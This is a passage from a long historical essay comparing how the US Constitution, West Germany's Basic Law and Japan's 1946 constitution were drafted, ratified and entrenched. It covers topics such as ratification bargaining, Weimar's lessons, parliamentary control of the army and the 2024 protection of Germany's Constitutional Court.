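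The delegates also discussed whether a limit has to come before the power it limits. The northern states would start with a majority in the lower house, and on 11 July the convention debated whether to let future legislatures decide when to redistribute the seats. Mason said that people in power "will not give it up, while they can retain it", and Edmund Randolph, also of Virginia, concluded that the Constitution had to make them. Morris objected that later generations would judge their own circumstances better than the convention could. Madison was surprised by this and said Morris must have "determined the human character by the points of the compass", because he trusted a northern majority but feared a western one.

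Sherman told the convention that Randolph and Mason had changed his mind, and the final text required a census every ten years. The rule has mostly worked, but after the 1920 census, when members from rural areas stood to lose seats, Congress failed to redistribute seats for the rest of the decade. Sherman's change of mind shows that argument had some influence. The delegates chose to meet in secret partly so they could change position without embarrassment, though Elster thinks secrecy also makes hard bargaining easier.

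In the 1980s, the economists Robert McGuire and Robert Ohsfeldt tested statistically whether self-interest influenced the delegates' votes. They found that the delegates' property and the economies of the places they represented both helped to predict how they voted on particular clauses and on ratification. The official record gives the Philadelphia votes by state, so the economists had to infer many individual votes from speeches and other evidence. Elster, who cites McGuire's work, accepts that personal interests explain some of the voting. But he says few scholars still defend the historian Charles Beard's claim that the framers acted mainly for their own economic gain, and he gives much more weight to the interests of the states.

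The veil therefore explains rather little about who got seats and votes, but it may explain more about the checks between branches. Although nearly everyone expected George Washington to be the first president, no state or faction could count on choosing the third or the tenth.

### How promised amendments won ratification

The most effective objection from the Constitution's opponents, the Antifederalists, was that it had no bill of rights. Alexander Hamilton replied in *The Federalist* that a list of rights would be dangerous, because forbidding the government to infringe them would imply that it otherwise had the power to do so. This did not satisfy the critics. Five states ratified quickly, three of them unanimously, but in Massachusetts, after three weeks of debate, supporters realised they were slightly behind.

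The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *John Hancock's Speech in the Massachusetts Convention* (2025) explains how the Federalists recovered by secretly drafting nine amendments and asking the popular governor, John Hancock, to present them as his own. Under their plan, the convention would ratify at once and recommend the amendments for later adoption. In return, they would support Hancock for re-election and then for vice president, or for president if Virginia stayed out and Washington was therefore ineligible. Hancock had been absent with gout, and supporters carried him into the hall. On 6 February 1788 the convention ratified by 187 votes to 168.

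Six of the remaining seven states also recommended amendments when they ratified. The table combines the official votes in the U.S. Senate's *Ratification of the Constitution* with estimates of the delegates' initial views from Teaching American History's *The Six Stages of Ratification*. The last column gives the minimum number of supporters who would have had to change sides to produce a majority against the Constitution.

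| State | Date in 1788 | Initial views, for and against | Final vote | Proposals sent with ratification | Switches needed to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 6 February | Slightly against | 187–168 | 9 | 10 |
| New Hampshire | 21 June | 52–52 | 57–46 | 12 | 6 |
| Virginia | 25 June | 84–84 | 89–79 | 40, half of them a bill of rights | 6 |
| New York | 26 July | 19–46 | 30–27 | 56, including 25 for a bill of rights | 2 |

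New Hampshire was the ninth state to ratify the Constitution, which was enough to bring it into effect. When the state's convention first met in February, supporters faced certain defeat, so they arranged a four-month adjournment instead of a vote, and the delay helped them.

New York's Antifederalists began their convention with a majority of more than two to one, but they lost bargaining power once the Constitution could take effect without their state. During the convention they learned that ten states had already ratified, so they could no longer prevent the new government and could only decide whether to join it. The southern part of the state was also threatening to secede if they refused.

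In Virginia, the Antifederalists tried to make amendments a condition of ratification and lost by 88 votes to 80. The state then ratified the Constitution and recommended the same changes. The opponents came close to withholding power until they had a bill of rights, but they accepted a promise of amendments from people who were about to control the new Congress.

The Constitution's supporters had several reasons to keep their promise of amendments. North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside the Union. Virginia and New York were calling for a second convention, which might have undone much of the first one's work. Madison had also promised amendments when he ran for the House. Congress sent twelve amendments to the states in September 1789, and North Carolina ratified the Constitution two months later. Rhode Island followed in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32. By December 1791 enough states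 had ratified ten of the twelve amendments, which became the Bill of Rights.

But the opponents no longer controlled what the amendments would contain, and the ones Congress proposed protected individuals from the new government while taking away almost none of its power. Massachusetts had asked for grand juries in serious criminal cases and juries in civil ones, and the Bill of Rights provides both. The state had also asked that every power not "expressly" delegated by the Constitution be left to the states, but the Tenth Amendment omits the word "expressly", which leaves room for implied federal powers. Congress also left out the state's requests to restrict direct taxes and federal control of elections.

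### Madison's case against repeating the experiment

Thomas Jefferson had suggested that any two of the three branches of government, each by a two-thirds vote, should be able to call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. Madison replied in *The Federalist 49* (1788), accepting that the people should be able to decide on "certain great and extraordinary occasions" but giving several reasons not to turn to them whenever the branches quarrelled.

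Madison argued that every appeal to the people would imply that the government was defective, and that frequent appeals would deprive it of the respect people give to old institutions. Appeals would also stir up public passions. He thought Americans had been lucky with their existing constitutions, which the states had mostly written during the Revolution, under conditions he did not expect to return. Danger had suppressed the passions most hostile to agreement, people trusted their patriotic leaders, and shared anger at the old government made them eager for new forms. No party spirit was attached to the changes.

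His greatest objection was that the branch that had exceeded its powers would usually win. He expected that branch to be the legislature, whose members were numerous and had friends and relatives everywhere. The influence that had won them their seats would also win them seats in the convention, where they would judge their own conduct.

Elster is less sure that danger helps. In his view, the crises that make people willing to write a constitution also encourage passion and threats, so the work tends to begin when conditions for doing it well are poor. The Philadelphia debates support both views to some extent. Fear of disunion led the delegates to a compromise, but Bedford and Morris also used that fear to threaten each other.

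Madison's essay appeared on 2 February 1788, four days before Massachusetts voted on ratification. Partisan feeling was strong and many Antifederalists wanted another convention, so he had a political reason to describe good founding conditions as rare. But if he was right, it made sense to entrench the results, because a later generation might not do as well.

### What else the founders entrenched

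Article V made two provisions harder to change than the rest. No amendment before 1808 could touch the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The convention added both in September 1787, a few days before it finished. John Rutledge of South Carolina said he could never agree to a procedure that let states without slaves alter the clauses on slavery. Sherman feared that three-quarters of the states might abolish the others or take away their equality in the Senate.

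Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the day the Constitution's protection for the slave trade expired. South Carolina had reopened its own trade in 1803 and brought in tens of thousands of people before the ban. Slavery itself needed no special clause, because until the Civil War the slave states always made up more than a quarter of the states, enough to block any amendment to abolish it.

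Enslaved people were nearly a fifth of the population in 1790, and they had no part in the bargain. Mason argued at Philadelphia that even selfish delegates should care about the poorest citizens, because within a few years their own descendants would be spread across every class. But he was speaking only of citizens, and he himself held many people in slavery. No delegate imagined that his grandchildren might be enslaved. Uncertainty about the future gave the delegates a reason to protect people only if they could imagine their own families in the same position.

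On 14 July, Madison and Wilson both warned against giving states equal votes in the Senate. Wilson said he would worry less about a mistake that time would correct, but he considered equal votes a "fundamental and a perpetual error". Madison predicted that the problem would grow with every new state. The largest state had about thirteen times as many people as the smallest in 1790, and nearly seventy times as many in 2020. Bedford had suggested that later meetings, ten or twenty years on, could repair any defects, but small states have had no reason to agree to end equal votes.

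### What the founders did not foresee

Some delegates doubted that their work would last long enough for distant problems to matter. Madison objected that one representative for every 40,000 people would eventually make the House too large, and at that ratio it would now have more than 8,000 members. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts responded by asking whether anyone supposed that so vast a country would still be one nation in 150 years. The Quill Project's *Research Assistants' Commentary* quotes the exchange.

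The framers knew about factions but did not plan for permanent national parties, which began to form within a few years. In *The Federalist 51*, Madison relied on ambitious officials to defend their own branch against the others. But members of Congress who belong to the president's party often gain more from the president's success than from defending Congress.

The framers also did not expect a large army in peacetime. The federal army had fewer than a thousand soldiers in 1789, and the United States now has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Congress still has to approve military funding, but it does so routinely. It last formally declared war in 1942, although American forces have since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq.

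These changes have strengthened the presidency, the office that Madison worried about least. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* says that *The Federalist* favoured weakening the legislature and strengthening the presidency because the legislature seemed likely to absorb the other branches' power. It adds that vast amounts of power have moved from the legislature to the presidency over the last century.

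The Constitution's original checks can make it hard for Congress to take back a power it has given the president. Congress can grant the power by ordinary law, but the president can veto a later law that revokes it. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so just over a third of either house can keep the power with the president.

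## West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 and its later amendments

The people who wrote West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, had an advantage over the Philadelphia delegates because they had lived under a democratic constitution and watched it fail. The Weimar Constitution of 1919 had not stopped Hitler from becoming a dictator in 1933, and they designed many of the new checks to correct particular weaknesses in it. But they had less freedom than the Americans, because three foreign powers occupied the country and had to approve whatever they wrote.

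### Bargaining with the occupiers

On 1 July 1948 the American, British and French military governors gave the heads of the eleven West German state governments three papers known as the Frankfurt Documents (reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, *Authorization for Convocation of a Constituent Assembly in the Trizone*). An assembly had to meet by 1 September and draft a democratic, federal constitution that guaranteed individual rights. If the governors approved the text, it would go to a referendum in each state and take effect once two-thirds of the states had accepted it. The Allies would keep control of foreign relations and disarmament, and could take back full powers in an emergency. Later amendments would also need their approval.

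The state leaders feared that a proper constitution for the western zones would make the division of Germany permanent. In German History in Documents and Images' *The “Koblenz Decisions” of the West German Minister Presidents*, dated 10 July, they proposed that a "parliamentary council" write a "basic law" that would not go to a referendum. The same collection's *U.S. Delegation Minutes of the Meeting between the Western Military Governors* records their meeting with the governors on 26 July. Karl Arnold of North Rhine-Westphalia warned that communists would use a referendum campaign to attack the text as an Allied law, and that a third of the states could then defeat it. When the governors said they would have to consult their capitals, the Germans offered to accept a referendum if the alternative was delay. The governors agreed to the name and passed on the objection to a referendum. The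 state parliaments ultimately ratified the Basic Law, without a referendum.

About 35 delegates then met from 10 to 23 August on Herrenchiemsee, an island in a Bavarian lake, and produced a complete draft. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, an American adviser was pleased with the result from the standpoint of American policy.

The Parliamentary Council began work in Bonn on 1 September. According to Birke's *Britain's Influence on the West German Constitution* (1995), the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) each had 27 of the 65 votes, and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP) had five. Either large party could have tried to outvote the other with the FDP and one or two votes from smaller groups. Both avoided this because they thought a constitution that one of them opposed would not last. The SPD could also have blocked ratification in several states,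 and rejection by any four of the eleven would have defeated the text.

The Allies could veto everything, but they disagreed about how much to demand. France and the United States wanted strong states and a limited central government, partly so that Germany could not threaten its neighbours again. The American governor, Lucius Clay, also distrusted the SPD, which wanted a central government strong enough to nationalise heavy industry. The British governor, Brian Robertson, argued that Germans would evade and undermine a constitution they had no confidence in. On 2 March 1949 the three governors jointly asked for changes that would give the states more control over taxes and legislation. The Germans made few concessions on the disputed points, and the talks had broken down by the end of the month.

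On 8 April the Allied foreign ministers, meeting in Washington, decided to accept less than the governors had demanded. They let the governors decide when to tell the Germans, and Clay held the message back. Robertson hinted at its contents to two leading Social Democrats on 14 April. On 20 April the SPD publicly rejected the Allied demands, which was much less risky than it appeared. The Germans received the message on 22 April, and the two sides reached a deal on 25 April.

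The Parliamentary Council passed the Basic Law on 8 May by 53 votes to 12. The military governors approved it four days later in their *Letter from the Military Governors to Dr. Konrad Adenauer* (German History in Documents and Images). They insisted that the Occupation Statute, which listed the powers the Allies were keeping, should override the Basic Law. They also insisted that the federal government should not take command of state police in an emergency without their permission. Bavaria's parliament voted against the Basic Law but accepted that it would be valid there too, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *The Frankfurt Documents*.

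Elster puts West Germany among the defeated countries that wrote constitutions under "more or less strict tutelage". In this case the tutelage was fairly loose. The Soviet Union was blockading Berlin, the Western powers wanted a functioning West German state, and they could not write its constitution themselves without discrediting it. The quarrel Birke describes was mostly about taxes and the powers of the states. The Allies largely let the Germans decide how to restrain chancellors, parties and future majorities.

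Neither of the two large parties knew who would govern, so on those checks they were behind something close to a real veil of uncertainty. At the first election, in August 1949, the CDU/CSU won 139 of 402 seats and the SPD won 131. The new parliament, the Bundestag, then elected Konrad Adenauer of the CDU as chancellor with exactly the 202 votes required. But when the parties could predict a rule's effects, they looked after their own interests. The CDU/CSU supported a British-style voting system and the SPD opposed it, because both expected the CDU/CSU to win under it. Buchanan and Tullock's theory would predict both kinds of behaviour.

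### What the drafters took from Weimar's collapse

Under the Weimar Constitution, the parliament could dismiss a chancellor without agreeing on a replacement. After the election of July 1932, the Nazis and the Communists together had more than half the seats. They could bring down any government, but they would never have formed one together. That September the parliament voted no confidence in Chancellor Franz von Papen by 512 votes to 42, with no successor in view.

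Article 67 of the Basic Law established the *constructive vote of no confidence*, which allows the Bundestag to remove a chancellor only by electing a new one with the votes of a majority of its members. It has done so once, in 1982, when Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt. The rule probably deserves less credit for stable government than it gets, because most Weimar governments fell when their coalitions broke up, which Article 67 cannot prevent.

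The deadlock of the early 1930s was dangerous because the president could govern without parliament. Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution allowed him to issue emergency decrees, and in 1932 President Paul von Hindenburg issued about sixty of them while parliament passed five laws. The Basic Law made the presidency largely ceremonial and gave it no such power.

Weimar's constitutional tribunal mainly settled disputes between governments or within a state, and ordinary citizens could not bring complaints to it. The Federal Constitutional Court, which opened in 1951, has far wider powers. *Resilience lite* (Böckenförde, 2024) counts 15 kinds of case it can hear. In 1961 the court stopped Adenauer from setting up a national television channel under federal control, because broadcasting belonged to the states. Adenauer complained about the ruling but obeyed it.

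The Basic Law also allows the court to ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the democratic order. Hitler's party had used democratic elections and freedoms to destroy democracy. The court banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it declined to ban another far-right party because the party was too weak to achieve its aims. A government could threaten democracy by using this power against its rivals, so it can only apply for a ban, and the court decides. It is doubtful that Weimar fell because it lacked such a power, since the authorities had banned the Nazi party after its failed coup in 1923 and later let it return.

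Article 79(3) was a response to the Enabling Act of March 1933, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 444 votes to 94, so Hitler could claim that he had followed the amendment procedure. But by the time of the vote, the police had arrested many Communist deputies and driven others into hiding, and Nazi paramilitaries stood in the chamber.

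Under Article 79(3), no majority can abolish the division of Germany into states, the states' basic role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state whose authorities are bound by law. Article 79 also requires every amendment to expressly change the constitution's text. In the Weimar period, parliament could depart from the constitution by a two-thirds vote without changing its text.

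The rest of the Basic Law is fairly easy to change. An amendment needs two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, but no referendum. Germany has amended its constitution more than sixty times, compared with 27 amendments to the much older US Constitution. The absolute ban covers only a small core, which partly answers Suber's objection to constitutions that nobody can change. The Basic Law can also be replaced, since under Article 146 it will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

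The Federal Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3). It came close in 1970, when it voted five to three to uphold an amendment that let a parliamentary body replace the courts in reviewing secret surveillance. A similar ban in 1933 would have made it harder for Hitler to claim legality, which may have mattered to the judges and civil servants who went on working for him, but it could not have protected Reichstag deputies from armed men.

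### Controls on an army that barely existed

In 1949 West Germany had no army, and the Basic Law contained no rules for one. After the Korean War began in 1950, the Western powers wanted German troops. The opposition had good reason to worry about a new army, because the Weimar army had acted almost as a state within the state, and from 1934 its soldiers swore a personal oath to Hitler.

Adenauer's coalition had a two-thirds majority after the 1953 election. In early 1954 it used that majority to amend the Basic Law and give the federal government authority over defence. The SPD voted against the amendment, which added hardly any new controls on how a government could use an army. Two years later the coalition had broken up, and Adenauer needed opposition support for any further amendment. The SPD had fought rearmament, but it was willing to vote for a military constitution if the army came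 under parliamentary control.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1955 | West Germany regains most of its sovereignty and joins NATO |
| July 1955 | The Bundestag permits up to 6,000 volunteers and sets up a board to vet senior officers |
| November 1955 | The first 101 volunteers receive their appointments |
| March 1956 | The constitutional amendments pass and take effect |
| July 1956 | The Bundestag introduces conscription |
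| April 1957 | The first conscripts report for duty |
| June 1957 | A law defines the parliamentary commissioner's powers |
| April 1959 | The first commissioner takes office |

The amendments of March 1956 gave peacetime command of the armed forces to the defence minister, who answers to parliament. In Weimar, the president had held command. The army's size and basic organisation had to appear in the budget, so a government could not expand it secretly. A permanent defence committee gained the powers of a committee of inquiry, and a quarter of its members could force it to investigate. The Bundestag would also appoint a parliamentary commissioner to protect soldiers' rights and help it supervise the army. Ernst Paul, a Social Democrat who had spent the Nazi years in Sweden, took the idea for the commissioner from a Swedish office. Another change made clear that fundamental rights bind the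 armed forces.

When these rules took effect, the army had a few thousand soldiers, and the government planned to expand it to about half a million. Generals did not yet have enough troops to resist the new controls, and the officer corps had not grown used to working without them. This is the clearest case in West Germany's history of limiting a power before it arrived. But the new organisation being restrained was under an established government, led by Adenauer, who accepted the controls because he needed votes to build the army.

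The commissioner did not start work until three years after the amendments, when the army already had well over 150,000 soldiers. The vetting board was much faster and rejected about fifty former senior officers before they could take up commands. The commissioner could not give orders, and relied on access to files and barracks and on reports to parliament. The 1956 rules also had unplanned consequences. In 1994 the Constitutional Court relied partly on them when it ruled that the government generally needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces into combat abroad.

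### Emergency powers in 1968

The Basic Law of 1949 left a gap in emergency powers. Its drafters distrusted such powers because of Weimar, and the Allies were keeping them for themselves anyway. When West Germany regained most of its sovereignty in 1955, the three Western powers kept the right to protect their troops there in an emergency until German law gave German authorities similar powers.

In 1960 the government published a draft amendment that would have let the cabinet rule by decree after a simple majority in the Bundestag declared an emergency. The SPD had enough seats after the 1961 election to block any amendment. The CDU/CSU and the SPD agreed only after they formed a coalition in 1966. On 30 May 1968, after large protests, the Bundestag passed the emergency laws by 384 votes to 100, with more than fifty Social Democrats voting against. The Allies gave up their reserved emergency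 rights when the laws took effect in June, though they kept their rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole until reunification.

Under the final version, declaring a state of defence normally requires the Bundesrat's consent and two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag. If the Bundestag cannot meet, a committee drawn from both chambers takes its place but cannot amend the constitution. Nobody may impair the work of the Constitutional Court. A new clause gives Germans the right to resist anyone trying to abolish the constitutional order if no other remedy is available. No government has declared a state of defence, so the safeguards are untested.

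West Germany adopted controls on its army in 1956, while the army was still small. The Allies, however, had already held emergency powers there for more than two decades when these passed to the Germans in 1968, with safeguards attached. The delay helped because the opposition's blocking minority kept a draft with weaker safeguards from becoming law. But waiting was relatively safe only because the Allies could act in the meantime.

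### Protecting the court in 2024

The Constitutional Court had great power, but its own position was weak. The Herrenchiemsee delegates thought the constitution should settle only the most important details about the court, according to the explanation in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024). Ordinary law fixed the number of judges, their terms and the majority needed to elect them. A bare majority in the Bundestag could therefore have lowered the voting requirement, created a third panel of judges and filled it with allies.

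Few politicians worried about this until, as Böckenförde explains, Poland's government undermined the independence of its highest courts through measures that were at least formally lawful, and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) gained support. In July 2024 the three governing parties and the CDU/CSU agreed on an amendment. The Bundestag approved it by 600 votes to 69 on 19 December, after the governing coalition had collapsed and with an early election due in February. Hamenstädt notes in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that Chancellor Olaf Scholz had lost a confidence vote only three days earlier. The Bundesrat agreed to the amendment on 20 December.

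The Basic Law now guarantees the Federal Constitutional Court's independence and the binding force of its decisions. It also fixes the court's two panels of eight judges, their single twelve-year terms and their retirement age of 68. The two-thirds majority required to elect judges, however, is set only in ordinary law. Michael Eichberger, a former judge of the court, told critics that the parties had feared a permanent blockade, because putting the requirement in the constitution would let a minority of just over a third stop all appointments and any change to the rule. The Basic Law does now allow ordinary law to let one chamber elect a judge when the other fails to.

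A hostile majority in the Bundestag could thus still lower the threshold and choose judges alone, but it could no longer take over the court quickly. The Bundestag elects eight of the sixteen judges, who serve twelve-year terms, so it fills on average fewer than three seats in a four-year parliament. Unless the majority also controlled the Bundesrat, it would usually need more than one parliamentary term to take over the court.

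After the February 2025 election, the amendment's sponsors would have had 414 votes, six short of the 420 they needed. *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), from the Federal Returning Officer, gives the final result as 208 of 630 seats for the CDU/CSU, 120 for the SPD and 85 for the Greens. The other vote would have come from a member of a small regional party who had also sponsored the bill. The FDP, which had helped to write the amendment, lost all its seats. The amendment might well have passed anyway, because the Left had 64 seats and had supported it in December, according to The Swiss Times' *Reform of the German Constitutional Court adopted* (2024). But the CDU has a party resolution against cooperating with the Left, and the Left could have demanded something in return for its votes. Blocking an amendment takes 211 votes, and although the AfD had only 152 seats, it and the Left together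 had 216.

In March 2025, after the election but before the new Bundestag met, the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens used the old one to loosen the constitution's limit on government borrowing. They knew they would soon lose the chance, because they would be seven votes short in the new Bundestag. Oppenhoff's *Bundestag adopts historic fiscal package* (2025) reports 512 votes in favour, when 489 were needed. The Constitutional Court had refused to stop the vote, as Noerr's *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* explains. An outgoing majority can therefore use the last weeks of a parliament to loosen a limit as well as to entrench one.

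The two-thirds rule for electing judges soon delayed an election. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three judges because many CDU/CSU members would not support one of the SPD's candidates, and it filled the seats only in September, after she had withdrawn. The government nevertheless saw no need to change the procedure, according to the Bundestag's *Keine Änderung bei Verfassungsrichterwahl geplant* (October 2026). The BSW, a new left-wing party that had missed entering parliament by fewer than 10,000 votes in the 2025 election, asked the court for a recount. A ruling was due, Melcher and Schmitt-Roschmann reported in *Bundesverfassungsgericht entscheidet zu BSW-Wahlbeschwerde* (November 2026). If the BSW entered parliament, it would take seats from the other parties and leave the amendment's sponsors further from two-thirds.

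### Why the Basic Law lasted

West Germany had a carefully written constitution, Western occupiers, a booming economy, a Cold War alliance and memories of a recent dictatorship all at once. It is impossible to tell from a single country how much each contributed, but some of the simpler explanations fail.

Good drafting alone was not enough. Böckenförde quotes the journalist William Shirer, who described the Weimar Constitution as almost flawless on paper. East Germany's constitution of October 1949 also borrowed from Weimar and guaranteed free speech and the right to strike, but the ruling party ignored these rights. East Germany was occupied too, so foreign troops alone cannot explain the difference either. The occupiers' aims mattered. The Western Allies permitted competing parties and kept enough power until 1955 to stop anyone from overthrowing the new order in its weakest years.

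Prosperity probably did a great deal to win West Germans over to the Basic Law. Unemployment was about 30% in 1932, when Weimar was collapsing, whereas in West Germany it fell from about 11% in 1950 to little more than 1% in 1960. When the political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed West Germans in 1959, only 7% named their political institutions as something they were proud of, while a third named the economy. Loyalty to the constitution seems to have grown after living standards did. West Germany therefore had a decade of good economic luck before many people were attached to the Basic Law, and it is hard to know how the Basic Law would have fared in a depression in 1950.

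The Cold War gave the Allies a reason to compromise in 1949 and gave the main German parties a common enemy. It also pushed West Germany to rearm little more than a decade after the Nazi surrender, which made new controls urgent. NATO membership limited what a German government could do with its army without its allies. Memories of dictatorship explain why the drafters chose these checks, and why Social Democrats insisted on controlling an army they had not wanted. But many voters of the 1950s had supported Hitler, so remembering the dictatorship did not guarantee that people would draw the same conclusions from it.

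The influence of the Basic Law's text is easiest to see when leaders had to make concessions to get what they wanted. In 1954 Adenauer had the two-thirds of the Bundestag needed to amend it, and he obtained authority over defence with few conditions. By 1956 he no longer had two-thirds, so the opposition secured parliamentary control of the army.

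## Japan's constitution of 1946

A small group of Americans wrote a complete constitution for Japan in nine days and told the Japanese government that its principles were not negotiable. The West Germans took eight months to write the Basic Law and spent much of that time arguing with the Allies. Japan's drafting period was the shortest of the four cases, and the Americans left an unusually clear record of why they hurried.

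### What the Americans wanted to change

Japan's Meiji Constitution of 1889 gave the emperor command of the army and navy. *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946), by the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee in Washington, explained how the armed forces had exploited this. They claimed to answer to the emperor alone, and the army and navy ministers had to be serving senior officers. Either service could bring down a cabinet by making its minister resign, or block a new one by refusing to supply a minister. The Diet, Japan's parliament, had little leverage because the previous year's budget took effect if it rejected a new one.

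The officials wanted guaranteed rights, a government that answered to an elected parliament, and only civilians as ministers. But they thought Douglas MacArthur, the American general in charge of the occupation, should order such reforms only as a last resort. They expected the Japanese to be less willing to support the reforms later if they knew the Allies had imposed them. Washington sent MacArthur this advice in January 1946.

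### From the leak to the American draft

A cabinet committee under the minister Joji Matsumoto had been revising the constitution since October 1945. On 1 February 1946 the newspaper Mainichi Shimbun published one of the committee's drafts and criticised it for preserving the status quo. The proposals Matsumoto formally submitted a week later were no bolder. They changed the description of the emperor from "sacred and inviolable" to "supreme and inviolable". They also kept an army and navy, as Courtney Whitney had warned MacArthur they would in his *Check Sheet, Government Section to Commander-in-Chief* (1946).

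Whitney, a general who had practised law in Manila, ran the Government Section of MacArthur's headquarters. On the day of the leak he sent MacArthur a legal opinion, SCAP Government Section's *Memorandum for the Supreme Commander* (1946), advising him that he had "unrestricted authority" to change Japan's constitution, except that he had to consult the Joint Chiefs of Staff before removing the emperor. This authority would last until the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries, adopted a policy on the subject. After that, the Soviet Union, China or the British Commonwealth could object to any constitutional order from MacArthur, and his decision would no longer be final. The commission was due to start work in Washington on 26 February.

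The dates in this table come mainly from the National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government*.

| Date in 1946 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February | Mainichi Shimbun publishes the draft; Whitney advises MacArthur that he is free to act |
| 2 February | Whitney recommends guiding the cabinet before it formally submits its proposals |
| 3 February | MacArthur gives Whitney three points that the constitution must contain |
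| 4 February | The Government Section starts drafting |
| 8 February | Matsumoto submits the cabinet's proposals |
| 12 February | The Americans finish their draft, and MacArthur approves it |
| 13 February | Whitney delivers it to Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida |
| 22 February | The cabinet decides in effect to accept it |
| 26 February | The Far Eastern Commission meets for the first time; the cabinet decides to base its own draft on the American one |
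| 4–5 March | Japanese and American officials work through the night on the final wording |
| 6 March | The Japanese government publishes the outline as its own |

MacArthur's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"* fill less than a page. The emperor would remain head of state, but subject to the constitution and the will of the people. Japan would renounce war, "even for preserving its own security", and would never have an army, navy or air force. The aristocracy would lose its political power.

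On 4 February Whitney told his staff to work in absolute secrecy and give the draft priority over everything else. According to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*, eight committees each took a subject, such as the legislature or the executive, and began handing in their drafts on 7 February. A steering committee then edited these into 92 articles.

Matsumoto and Yoshida expected to discuss the cabinet's proposals when Whitney arrived on 13 February. Three American officers described the meeting in *Record of Events on 13 February 1946*, and the National Diet Library finds no major differences between their account and Matsumoto's. Whitney called the cabinet's proposals "wholly unacceptable", handed over the American draft and waited in the garden while the ministers read it. When Yoshida's aide Jiro Shirasu came out, Whitney said he was enjoying "the warmth of atomic energy",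 six months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Whitney told the ministers that MacArthur did not require them to adopt the draft, but that he had been protecting the emperor from Allies who wanted to investigate him as a war criminal, and could not promise to succeed. The new constitution, Whitney said, would make the emperor "practically unassailable". He called it the conservatives' last chance to stay in power and said that if the cabinet refused to sponsor the draft, MacArthur would put its principles before the people himself.

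Nine days later Matsumoto asked how many of the articles were unalterable. Whitney answered that the whole document was basic, though the Japanese could adjust its wording and some procedures (Ellerman, 1946, *Meeting of General Whitney, Colonel Kades, Commander Hussey, Lt. Col. Rowell*). Matsumoto also asked to move the renunciation of war into the preamble, but one of Whitney's officers replied that it would have real force only in the body of the constitution.

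### How much the deadline explains

Whitney's memorandum is strong evidence that the Americans were thinking about the Far Eastern Commission. In *Courtney Whitney's Memorandum Regarding Constitutional Reform, February 1, 1946*, the National Diet Library says his staff had learned of the commission's interest in the constitution from a meeting with its forerunner. After Shirasu wrote to ask for a slower approach, Whitney warned in his *Letter from General Whitney to Mr. Shirasu* (1946) that if Japan delayed, outsiders might force a much harsher constitution on it. On 22 February, four days before the commission's first meeting, he told Matsumoto that "speed is essential", and that MacArthur could put the document through because he was "in complete charge of the situation".

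However, 26 February was not a strict legal deadline. On Whitney's reading, MacArthur's authority would shrink when the commission adopted a policy, and it did not adopt its principles for the constitution until 2 July, though Whitney could not have known in February how slowly it would work. Whitney also thought that MacArthur could still approve a constitution that the Japanese government proposed, because approving one was not the same as ordering one, though the commission could review his actions. This distinction shows why it was so useful to have the cabinet present the American draft as its own. The commission would then be reviewing a Japanese proposal that was already public.

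MacArthur had other reasons to move quickly. He wanted voters to see the draft well before the general election on 10 April. He also wanted to keep the emperor, whose cooperation made the occupation easier, and a democratic constitution would weaken the case for putting him on trial. The leak probably explains why the Americans wrote the text themselves, because it convinced them that the cabinet would not produce an acceptable one. The commission better explains why they wrote it in nine days.

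The opportunity existed because, for a few weeks, nobody who objected could stop MacArthur. The veil of uncertainty played little part, since MacArthur knew that he might soon lose some of his authority and the conservatives knew how weak they were.

The outline of 6 March surprised even the American government. The commission asked MacArthur to postpone the election to give people time to consider the draft, and to send an officer to Washington to discuss it. He refused both requests. Australian diplomats reported in *Legation in Washington to Department of External Affairs* that the commission also wanted to pass judgment on the final text before it became law. In June MacArthur replied that the commission could set guiding policy but had no power to require prior approval.

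### What changed before promulgation

The Japanese government secured its first important change before the Diet saw the text. The American draft proposed a legislature with a single chamber. At the meeting on 13 February, Matsumoto objected that one party would win a majority and go to an extreme, and then another would win and go to the opposite extreme. MacArthur agreed to a second chamber as long as voters chose its members.

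The April election was the first in which Japanese women could vote, and Yoshida became prime minister in May. On 20 June the emperor submitted the new constitution to the Diet as an amendment to the old one. A committee of the House of Representatives under Hitoshi Ashida examined it, and a subcommittee met in private from 25 July to 20 August to agree on changes.

The National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* lists what the two chambers changed. The House of Representatives stated more clearly that sovereignty belonged to the people. It added rights to a minimum standard of living and to compensation for people harmed by officials or acquitted after detention. It also required the prime minister to be a member of the Diet. The House of Peers, the old aristocratic chamber, added a guarantee of universal adult suffrage. The commission's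 July principles had called for several of these changes, so not all of the ideas were Japanese.

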